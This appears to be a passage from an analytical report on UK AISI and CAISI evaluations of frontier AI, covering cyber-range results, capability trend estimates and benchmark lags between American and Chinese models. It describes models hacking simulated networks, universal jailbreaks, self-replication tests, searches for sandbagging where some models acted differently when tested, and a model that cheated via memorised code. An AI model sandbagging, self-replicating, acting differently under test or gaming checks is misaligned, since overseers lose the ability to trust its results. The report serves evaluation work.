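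UK AISI suggested that hacking skill may be a by-product of general progress in reasoning, coding and autonomy, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also noted. If so, other developers' models should soon reach a similar level without special training. Two strong models from different companies within a month are consistent with this idea but cannot confirm it, because a cyber test does not show how a developer trained its model.

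UK AISI expected undefended networks to soon become too easy to be useful for comparing the best models. In April it announced that it would build ranges with stronger security, monitoring and responses to attacks.

### Zero Energy, the harder range

On 1 December 2026 the institute published its first results from such a range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company with valuable commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps and did not deliberately build in a route to the target. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped review the design. It found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026).

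The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own administration. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and security software on the machines. The model had to gain administrative control of the research section without being told how.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that UK AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts, and an unrelated technical fault ended the other. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

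Twelve successes in twelve attempts give a Wilson interval of about 76% to 100%. The sample is barely larger than those for The Last Ones, but the result is one-sided enough to support a strong claim. The result does not show which of the two Astra models is more reliable.

GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Its median attempt took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The medians for GPT-6 Astra were 42.6 hours and $429. The "five hours" in several headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

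UK AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges. Because no route had been planted, this behaviour is more informative than a success on The Last Ones, where a model could rely on weaknesses the designers had put there.

The test had a serious flaw. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services from the start, though they still had no passwords. UK AISI had meant them to break through the outer machines first. The results therefore show what the models can do from inside the network, but provide little evidence about whether they could have got in.

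Other conditions helped the models. UK AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. The security software ran automatically, but nobody responded to alerts. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The systems lacked security updates from September onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

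UK AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported. That description is reasonable for the models' ability on this network, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the results. It doesn't extend to real networks with a security team, where the models might do worse.

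Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results were not proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. Nor, he said, were they evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, because real networks often contain old systems that nobody has updated, and Zero Energy had none. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. He based that judgement on the NCSC's knowledge of ordinary security practice as well as on the test.

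UK AISI plans to fix the network's isolation and test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Comparing the two sets of results would show how much of the models' success depended on the access they received by mistake.

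## Results pooled over time: the UK trend reports

A result on one cyber range describes one model on one network. To estimate how fast AI is improving, UK AISI has to combine results from many models tested over several years. It has published two main analyses of this kind, a broad report in December 2025 and a post on cyber abilities in May 2026.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies until the end of 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came out on 18 December 2025. The report draws on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023 and includes models from 2022 to October 2025. Most of the models appear only as unlabelled points on a chart.

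UK AISI usually ran every task ten times with each model and averaged the success rates. It then drew a line through the best score so far at each release date, so the line can never fall. This is a sensible way to show what the best available model can do, but it has a slight upward bias because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If five equally capable models each had an independent standard error of five percentage points, the best score would on average be almost six points above their true ability. This bias is small compared with a rise from 10% to 50%, but it makes small steps unreliable. UK AISI warned readers not to read much into small differences.

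The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promised a "clear, authoritative picture" of what leading systems can do. But the institute cautioned that the results were a snapshot rather than a forecast, and that scores on controlled tasks might not carry over to real use.

The table shows the main measures and how current they are.

| Measure | Earlier result | Latest result in the report | Standing in December 2026 |
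|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks, success rate | Just over 10%, early 2024 | 50% | Overtaken: two models reached about 70% on expert-level tasks in spring 2026 |
| Length of cyber task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 | Overtaken |
| Software tasks of an hour or more, success rate | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 | Probably overtaken |
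| Open biology questions, compared with experts | 40% below, 2022 | 60% above | A 2025 figure |
| Simplified self-replication tasks, success rate | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 | A 2025 figure |
| Expert time needed to defeat biological safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a system released six months later | A 2025 figure |

UK AISI wrote that it aimed to publish regular editions, but no second one appears to have followed by early December 2026. It has published narrower trend analyses instead. For example, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concerns how well people can oversee AI agents.

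### Findings on dangerous abilities

The rise in success on apprentice-level cyber tasks is too large for most measurement problems to explain. The labels are less reliable, because the AI Security Institute equated the apprentice level with less than a year of experience in its summary but with one to three years in its glossary. "From apprentice to expert" therefore describes progress only loosely, and the success rate on a given set of tasks is a better measure.

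Even that rate depends partly on the evaluator. UK AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The better scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens a basic one needed. A trend line measures progress in models only if evaluators keep their tools the same or retest older models with the new ones.

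UK AISI compared models with people who held doctorates or had equivalent experience, using more than 280 open-ended questions each in chemistry and biology. The experts scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, because UK AISI had made the questions difficult. The best models scored 60% higher than the biology experts in relative terms, or about 61%. On biology questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the experts scored 44% and the best models roughly 83%. These are big leads, but "90% better than experts" sounds like a larger gap than the one between those two scores. Language models graded the answers to these troubleshooting questions, and in 2024 UK AISI had found only moderate agreement between such a grader and people.

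UK AISI got more direct evidence about risk from a study that asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. Those with access to a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have.

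To check how it scored the feasibility of protocols written by models, UK AISI had some of them carried out in a laboratory. It also reported that beginners with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed, but they may also have been more diligent, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the model caused their success. On another task, designing plasmids (small circular pieces of DNA), models could find the right sequences in databases but often failed to put them together in the correct order.

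The self-replication tests cover steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission, such as renting computing power. The result in the table comes from 11 of the 20 tasks in RepliBench, UK AISI's benchmark for this ability. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy and keep it running. A real attempt would require all of these steps in sequence, without anyone noticing, so an average of 60% on separate, simplified tasks is weak evidence of how likely a model is to succeed. UK AISI judged success in real conditions unlikely at the time.

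UK AISI also looked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Models could do this when told to. An automated search of more than 2,700 records of earlier tests found no model that openly reasoned about underperforming without being told to, although a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. UK AISI acknowledged that the search could miss a model that kept such reasoning out of its written record.

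### Findings on safeguards and influence

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. It measured the strength of the safeguards by how long its experts took to find one. This time rose from ten minutes to over seven hours between two systems released six months apart, which is the basis for UK AISI's headline that the later system took about 40 times as much effort to defeat.

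Two unnamed systems are weak evidence of a trend. The AI Security Institute also reported that recent systems from different developers required very different amounts of effort, even for the same kind of request. The 40-fold gap could therefore reflect a more careful developer as much as the six months between the systems. Knowing their names would help a lot to settle this. The institute did say that progress can look rapid or very slight depending on which systems and kinds of misuse are measured, and that it had seen much less improvement outside biology.

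More capable models were not clearly harder to attack. In data from a public competition, models' scores on difficult science questions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097). UK AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them. This is plausible and fits the differences between developers, but the weak correlation alone cannot establish the cause.

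The findings on influence come from studies in which participants talked to a model about a political issue and UK AISI compared their attitudes before and after. Larger models changed people's minds more, and extra training aimed at persuasion had a greater effect than size. The methods that made models more persuasive often also made their claims less accurate.

In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In experiments, people who used a chatbot learned about as much, and came to believe about as little misinformation, as people who searched the internet. UK AISI noted that other studies had found otherwise. In a separate survey of 2,028 people, 33% had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4% did so daily. The report's summary slightly overstates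 the 33% as "over a third".

The report also puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, using other organisations' data. In July 2026 UK AISI published its own measurement of the gap in cyber, which has replaced the earlier estimate for that domain only.

### How UK AISI measures the length of cyber tasks

The May 2026 cyber post updates one measure from the December report, the length of task that a model can complete. AISI first assigns each task in its suite a human time, the time a cyber expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on all the tasks, with a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task.

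The last step is to find the model's time horizon at 80% success. The December report credits METR for the method. METR fits an S-shaped curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L / h₅₀)ᵇ)

Here L is the human time for a task, p(L) is the model's chance of success, h₅₀ is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1, the chance is 80% for tasks a quarter as long as h₅₀, so a model that completes 64-minute tasks half the time would have an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The values of b and h₅₀ are illustrative because UK AISI did not publish its fitted equations in the post, but 16 minutes is its actual estimate of the 80% horizon for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

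UK AISI next places the horizons of the leading models in order of time and fits exponential growth to them:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T)

The horizon at the start is h₀, t is the number of months since then, and T is the doubling time. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the horizon follows a straight line with a slope of 1/T. If T is 8 months, the horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year (2^(12/8)), and if T is 4.7 months, it grows about 5.9-fold. A horizon of 16 minutes would therefore reach about 45 or 94 minutes after one year, and about two hours or more than nine hours after two. A modest error in T leads to a very large error in a long forecast. UK AISI warned that the curve was neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

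### The fall from eight months to 4.7

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months for 80% success. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. AISI did not calculate a new doubling time from their results because it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

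The two estimates don't show that progress almost doubled in speed over one winter, because they appear to cover different periods. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. UK AISI did not state in the post which period the eight-month estimate covers, but in the December report it described growth from early 2023 onwards. If progress sped up in late 2024, a trend line from early 2023 would combine slower early growth with faster later growth and give a longer doubling time, even if the pace did not change between November and February.

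A study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, shows how much the starting date affects the estimated doubling time. The study used METR's method and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm calculated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. These figures differ by about as much as UK AISI's two estimates, even though they come from the same study with no new round of testing.

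In December, UK AISI had also described its eight-month figure as an upper bound, so the true doubling time may already have been shorter. The December chart used only experts' estimates of how long tasks take humans, whereas the later analysis included measured times. The evidence for faster growth since late 2024 is good, because METR's data on software tasks also imply a doubling time of about four months for that period. The size of the change is much less certain. UK AISI could clarify it by calculating both estimates over the same period, with the same tasks and human times.

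### Weak points in the estimate

The task set may have changed between estimates. The suite had 95 tasks in the GPT-5.5 report but 70 in a July comparison, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The May post does not give the number of tasks. A horizon is less sensitive to such changes than a plain success rate because it accounts for the length of each task, but it still shifts if the new tasks are easier or harder for a model than old ones of the same length. AISI partly accepted this point by limiting its claims to tasks similar to those in its suite.

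The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time under the 2.5-million-token limit, but this does not show that it would succeed on 80% of such tasks in general. If the six are a random sample of long cyber tasks, the Wilson interval for the share it could solve has a lower end of about 61%. It would have to solve 16 out of 16 to bring the lower end above 80%. UK AISI acknowledged that a larger sample could move the horizon in either direction.

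When a model succeeds on every long task, the data also set no clear upper limit on its estimated horizon. To show the uncertainty, UK AISI resampled its tasks and attempts 1,000 times and recalculated the horizon each time, but no new sample can contain a longer task than the original. Without failures on long tasks, there is little evidence of where the model would begin to fail, and the estimate of the curve's steepness, b, is close to a guess. UK AISI therefore described some of the latest models as at the limit of what the suite can measure.

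Errors in the estimated human times affect the doubling time only if the percentage error varies with the length of the task. If every estimate is twice as long as it should be, all horizons double but the doubling time stays the same. But suppose the estimates are right for short tasks, while a task estimated at eight hours really takes four. A model series whose horizon seems to have grown from 15 minutes to eight hours in 20 months seems to have doubled it five times, or once every four months. The real growth, from 15 minutes to four hours, is four doublings, or one every five months. This error is a real possibility because UK AISI had only a few measured human times for its six longest tasks. UK AISI pointed this out and added that other experts might be faster or slower than those it had timed.

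The trend also rests on a small number of models. AISI tested how much this matters by refitting the line to the models that came before Mythos Preview, leaving out one at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to the horizon growing between 5.3-fold and 7.6-fold in a year, so no single model is responsible for the result. The check does not test other choices, most importantly the decision to start in late 2024, and it cannot detect an error that affects all the models in the same way.

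The token limit is one such common factor. UK AISI kept it low so that it could compare models over time, and acknowledged that this understates what the models can do. Its July study of larger token budgets found that the low limit also makes the trend look slower. Of the known problems, this one most clearly biases the results in one direction.

### Checking a pooled chart from outside

The December report does not name the models tested, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the same models or see whether a rise came from one developer or many. The AI Security Institute also plotted models by their first release date, even though it sometimes tested a later version. It says this may make progress look slower than it was. Readers cannot correct for this without knowing which points are affected.

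The May post is easier to examine because it names some models and explains its main choices. A reader could refit the trend line from the plotted horizons, for example with a different starting date, but could not check the horizons themselves, because they depend on private tasks, human task times and records of each attempt. The May chart also does not show how many successes involved the kind of cheating that UK AISI later found in its cyber evaluations.

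Comparison with other organisations' data partly addresses this problem. UK AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months is somewhat longer, but it covers a different period and different tasks. Doubling times of between four and six months on three sets of tasks make it unlikely that the growth comes from a peculiarity of UK AISI's suite. However, all three use METR's approach, so they could share its weaknesses, such as the assumption that the time a task takes humans is a good measure of how hard it is for a model.

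On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of AI systems that could build themselves without human control. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* linked his comments to UK AISI's research and cited the doubling time of eight months and its fall to under five. Those estimates concern hacking tasks and do not measure whether AI can develop better AI, so they are at most indirect evidence for his warning.

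The next day UK AISI wrote that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber abilities would slow, as The Jakarta Post reported. Its new evidence was that two models had succeeded on Zero Energy. That result shows that the best models had become much more capable since April, but passing a new and harder range does not give a doubling time. To estimate one, UK AISI would need more tasks that take people longer than 12 hours. If it also released each named model's result on every task and the human times, others could recalculate the trend without seeing the tasks.

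## Benchmark comparisons: how far Chinese models lag

UK AISI's trend reports estimate how fast the best models improve, while CAISI has used benchmark scores to measure how far Chinese models are behind American ones. Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published six such comparisons, one of them with UK AISI. The most quoted result is the lag, which is the time between a model's release and the earlier release of a leading model with the same measured ability.

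### The reports of 2025

For its first comparison, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost all of them. In December CAISI published a shorter report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which also gave scores for six of the earlier models. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

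| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
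| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |

The size of the gap depends on the kind of task and on which American model is compared. GPT-5 led V3.1 by more than 33 percentage points on Cybench but by less than one on MMLU-Pro. V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the test, on six of these eight benchmarks. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in the press release that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." These results support his comment for cyber tasks, but it is too sweeping for the rest.

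CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The two models tied on Cybench, and Kimi scored 14 points higher on CVE-Bench. Kimi also had the highest SMT 2025 score in the table, though it led GPT-5 by less than one of the 58 problems.

### How CAISI runs a model

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so CAISI could run it on cloud servers it controlled. It did the same with GLM-5.2 (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The results therefore describe the downloadable models, without any filters the developers may add to their own services.

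However, a mistake in the setup could make the model look worse than it is. CAISI used the developers' recommended settings and repeated tests whose results the developers had already published. It reproduced DeepSeek's score for V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. These GLM-5.2 results also showed that the model lost little accuracy in the compressed form CAISI used, which stores weights in 8 bits instead of 16. Z.ai appears to serve the same form to its customers.

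Such details affect the scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics benchmarks without a prompt that Z.ai supplies for them. The checks are also incomplete because they used science and mathematics questions, which a model answers without tools. A fault in how V4 Pro called its tools could have gone unnoticed and lowered its scores on agent tasks, where it did much worse than the American models. Reproducing one of DeepSeek's agent scores would have been a better check.

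CAISI gave all models the same basic scaffold and token budget on each agent benchmark. It measured the budget in "weighted" tokens, which are the sum of all output tokens, 23% of distinct input tokens, and 2% of total input tokens, including repeats. For example, an agent that writes 400,000 tokens and reads 1 million distinct tokens (10 million counting repeats) uses 400,000 + 230,000 + 200,000 = 830,000 weighted tokens. The limit was 1 million for hacking tasks and for PortBench, a software benchmark, and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified.

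These limits make the comparison fair in one sense, but tight limits can hide differences between models. UK AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens, so CAISI may have understated the lead of the best American models. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the American models' abilities with their system-level safeguards switched off so that blocked requests would not distort the comparison.

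### From answers to an ability score

Not every model has been tested on every benchmark, so a simple average of scores could make a model tested only on the hard ones look weak. CAISI therefore uses a method based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question, and estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together.

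CAISI chose the simplest version, in which each task has only one parameter, its difficulty. The chance that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped function on the right. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out.

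For the V4 Pro report, CAISI fitted this equation to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. It then stretched the scale so that 400 points correspond to tenfold odds, the convention of Elo ratings in chess:

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

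GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times (10^1.15) V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a success rate of 93%. If V4 Pro solves a harder task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61% of the time. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 can only improve the rate to about 99%.

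A fourteenfold difference in the odds of solving each task becomes a smaller difference across a whole benchmark, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and a 10% chance of solving each task in the other half. It would score 50% overall and GPT-5.5 would score about 80%, which is only a fourfold difference in odds.

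### From a score to a number of months

CAISI converts an ability score into a lag by finding when American models reached the same level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also drew one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, counting a model as leading if it scored higher than every earlier model from its country. The two lines were also roughly eight months apart.

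If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose by 460 points in the eight months to GPT-5.5, or roughly 58 points a month. At that rate, the 95% margin of error for V4 Pro's score, 28 points, is equivalent to about half a month. Chance variation therefore has little effect on the estimated lag compared with the choice of benchmarks.

The lag compares the present Chinese level with a past American level, so it also doesn't directly measure how long Chinese developers will take to match the newest American models. If an American company released a much better model tomorrow, the gap in ability would grow at once, but V4 Pro would still match a model from eight months before it.

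### Why DeepSeek's figures implied two months

CAISI calculated that DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's own evaluation put the lag at eight months. It scored Opus 4.6 at 999 and V4 Pro at 800, a gap that corresponds to roughly a threefold difference in the odds of solving a task.

The table combines the scores from the V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 reports, rounded to whole percentages. A dash means that CAISI gave no score.

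| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32, partly estimated | 39 | 32 | 46 | 71 | 66 |
| ExploitBench (cyber) | – | 21 | – | – | 41 | 57 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 44 | 42 | 41 | 60 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74 | 75 | 73 | 79 | 81 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46 | – | – | 63 | 79 | – |
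| FrontierScience (science) | 74 | 75 | 74 | 72 | 79 | 83 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 87 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 99 | 90 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 98 | 92 | 94 | 99 | 95 |

CAISI's own results partly support DeepSeek. V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and on all three mathematics benchmarks, and was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond. It was well behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and DeepSeek had not reported results for any of these. DeepSeek's figures may therefore all be correct and still give too favourable an impression, because a developer can choose which results to publish. CAISI chose its overall set of benchmarks before it knew the results.

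Another advantage of PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 is that their tasks are not public. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. A model cannot have learned the answers from a public copy. By contrast, when the later GLM-5.3 was tested on open-source code, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

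The kind of task probably explains at least as much of V4 Pro's lower scores on private tests as secrecy does, so those scores do not prove that it had memorised public ones. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows almost the same pattern, scoring 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, compared with 74% and 44% for V4 Pro. PortBench may separate strong models from weaker ones better than SWE-bench Verified does. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of 285 hard capture-the-flag tasks.

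### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The release dates imply lags of about six months overall and four months in cyber. CAISI fitted a separate scale to the cyber results, so one model can have two lags.

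Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it much weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench. On ExploitBench, a model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known security flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones, while Mythos Preview reached 57%. A four-month lag can therefore mean a large difference in current ability.

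The drop in lag from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2 is weak evidence that Chinese developers were catching up. The two models' scores are close on every benchmark they share except CTF-Archive-Diamond, where part of V4 Pro's score is an estimate. CAISI's July comparison also left out abstract reasoning, which had contributed heavily to V4 Pro's deficit. If each domain counts equally, V4 Pro's average score in the table is 7.7 points below Opus 4.6's when abstract reasoning is included and 5.3 points below when it is excluded.

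Six days after CAISI released the GLM-5.2 report, the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 a week earlier but had not yet made its weights public. The institutes ran only a few tests because of how the company hosted the model.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, the milestone at which an attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

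Kimi K3 also finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, which gives a Wilson interval of about 2% to 40% for its success rate. The institutes did not state a lag in months. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, averaged 16 steps on the same range, so five months is a reasonable estimate of the lag on this range. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish the attack, only three months earlier. The lag is therefore shorter when measured by the first complete attack instead of average progress, but a single success is weak evidence for the shorter lag.

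Kimi K3's ability score is less certain than those of the other models because it is based on ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on this benchmark in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one, and the institutes did not explain the difference. The difference is much smaller than Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2, so it does not change their order.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. As Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) noted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, the assessment covers only cyber ability, where CAISI considers GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model. CAISI's parent agency estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. NIST listed no newer report on a Chinese model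 as of 24 November 2026.

### Other estimates of the lag

UK AISI measures the gap between open and closed models, whatever country they come from. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* put the gap in cyber ability at four to seven months. Unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

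The estimate of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 capture-the-flag tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months before it. UK AISI gave less weight to the second result because it has few cyber ranges. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going.

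DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the capture-the-flag tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best cyber models even then, so its lag on that range was longer than the headline suggests. UK AISI acknowledged that it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The token limit seems to have made little difference to the comparison. When UK AISI raised it from 2.5 million to 50 million and used its full suite of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models.

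In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a separate cyber index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models. CAISI's estimate was about four months.

| Source | Model and field | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's results, as CAISI interpreted them | V4 Pro, DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks | About 2 |
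| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four domains | About 6, from release dates |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4, from release dates |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 on single tasks, almost 7 on ranges |
| AISI, July 2026 | V4 Pro, single cyber tasks | 5 |
| AISI, tests in 2025 | Open-weight models, cyber | 6 to 10 |
| UK AISI's Trends Report, December 2025 | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 to 8 |
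| CAISI, September 2026, as The Straits Times reported | GLM-5.3, cyber | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |

Most of these figures measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Comparing countries helps judge the competition between American and Chinese developers. Comparing open and closed models shows how long defenders have before anyone can download an ability that developers still control. The two comparisons overlap in 2026 because the leading open models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. They would no longer overlap if an American company released the best open model. The figure in the Trends Report differs from both because it measures general ability.

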